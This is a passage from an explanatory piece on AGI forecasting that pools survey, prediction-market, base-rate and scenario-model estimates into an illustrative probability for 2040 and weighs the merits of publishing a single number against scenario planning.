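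Whether AGI has already arrived depends on the definition. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require robotics. In late October 2025, the estimate on its question page, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), was October 2027, while the median for the harder question was June 2033. A system could pass the easier test without affecting the harder forecast. With Samotsvety's adversarial Turing test, a forecaster can condition on non-arrival only with good reason to think that no current system would pass, and the lack of an announced pass is weak evidence if nobody has run the test.

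Old forecasts also lack evidence that appeared later, and conditioning on AGI not having arrived yet doesn't add it. Even LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026 are already dated. The Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The median expert also gave 2030 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of reaching eight hours, but at METR's measured rate of one doubling every 129 days, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about six months.

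If the pool includes a model of recent progress, also raising LEAP's AGI probability to account for progress since its forecast would count the same evidence twice. It is simpler to leave LEAP's forecast unchanged and account for that progress only through the model, weighted by how much the forecaster trusts it.

### An illustrative baseline for 2040

The following baseline is an illustration of the method. It gives the probability that AI able to pass LEAP's written test will exist by the end of 2040, with no assumption that progress continues undisturbed. It uses five inputs:

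| Input | Starting figures | Used for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 38% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL by 2040 | 32% |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 80% by 2100 and, if so, 25% by 2039 | 22% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 50% by June 2033, 75% by June 2045 | 66% |
| Base rate | 1 in 300 for the first year, starting in 1956 | 4% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown | 85% |

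Converting ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL curves to the easier test and averaging them gave a 39% probability by 2040. The same conversion gives about 10% by the end of 2026. If the test hasn't been met by then, the probability of meeting it by 2040 is (39% − 10%)/90% = 32%. A forecaster using this method for a real decision should replace the 2023 answers with those from the survey's December 2024 round.

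**LEAP.** The unconditional probability is about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), and interpolating to 2040 gives 22%. If the panel took two years to agree that a system had passed the test, the probability of a system passing by 2040 would be about 25%.

A straight line between the median and upper quartile of the Metaculus forecast gives a 66% chance of AGI by the end of 2040. The median has changed little since that forecast, and Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the question page shows it at September 2032. Removing the chance of arrival before the end of 2026 would lower the 66% by a few points, while dropping the robotics requirement would raise it.

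**Base rate.** Davidson's formula gives 4% for 2027–2040.

**AI Futures Project.** Lifland and colleagues give no figure for 2040, so the 85% is an assumption. It assumes a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 if developers go as fast as they can, a 70% chance if they deliberately slow down, and a 25% chance that they slow down: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85%.

The pool needs weights. A cautious forecaster might trust broad panels and the base rate, while someone impressed by recent progress might rely mainly on Metaculus and the AI Futures Project:

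| Input | Used for 2040 | Cautious weights | Progress-led weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 32% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LEAP | 22% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Metaculus | 66% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Base rate | 4% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| AI Futures Project | 85% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| **Linear pool** | | **32%** | **57%** |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | | **26%** | **58%** |

The weights affect the result most. Switching from one set to the other adds 25 percentage points under the linear pool and 32 under the geometric mean of odds, while changing the pooling rule shifts the result by at most about six. Equal weights give results in between, 42% under the linear pool and 36% under the geometric mean. Both sets of weights are arbitrary, but they are no further apart than those of Epoch AI's staff, whose weights on biological anchors alone differed by 0.69.

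The base rate is the most questionable input, because it works better as a prior than as a competing forecast. Removing it and rescaling the cautious weights raises the linear pool from 32% to 42% and the geometric mean of odds from 26% to 42%, so nearly all of the difference between the two rules came from the base rate's 4% estimate.

How definitions are treated has a smaller effect here. Using only the HLMI answers would raise the ESPAI input to about 47% and add three percentage points to the cautious linear pool. A different target would matter more because it would change every input. A test that included skilled manual work would lower most of them, and one based on explosive economic growth might lower them a great deal.

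Replacing the assumed 85% with 60% lowers the cautious forecaster's linear pool by only 2.5 points, but the progress-led forecaster's by nearly nine. The progress-led result therefore depends heavily on trusting a small group whose largest recent source was METR's study of one company.

### Whether to publish one number

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of treating the forecasts as point estimates. Planners would choose futures that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, then develop responses to each. They would also decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider. Suggested triggers include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

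The researchers directed, fact-checked and revised their report, but language models drafted most of the text. Readers should check its factual details, including its description of FAOL, against the original sources, but they can judge its case for scenarios on its merits.

Part of that case is that people can't decide what to do from a probability alone. A government that learns an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a treaty or a research programme would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the date would change under different levels of investment. People who accept the same forecast may also act differently because their aims and tolerance for risk differ.

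A single number also doesn't show how much the inputs disagree. In the illustration, weighting the five inputs equally gives 42%, but none of them is within nine points of that. A reader could easily mistake 42% for the view of a typical expert.

The argument for publishing a number is that people will use one anyway. Planners who develop several scenarios still have to divide their budget among them, and calling a scenario "plausible" implies that its probability is high enough to matter. When a source gives several results without combining them, readers often pick one. Most of the articles that cited a date from the 2023 ESPAI results did this. A published number also lets others score the forecaster later, whereas "a realistic possibility" is consistent with almost any outcome.

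The two approaches are compatible. A forecaster can publish the inputs, the weights and the range of results together, and decision-makers can check whether the range matters to them. Suppose some preparation costs C and saves B if AGI arrives by 2040. It is worth paying for if

P(AGI by 2040) > C/B.

If the preparation costs a tenth of what it would save, it is worthwhile under all four results in the illustration, which range from 26% to 58%, so the decision-maker doesn't need to settle the weights. If it costs 40% of what it would save, it is worthwhile under the progress-led weights but not under the cautious ones. The decision-maker then has to work out which sources to trust, and a single published average would not have shown that the decision depends on this.
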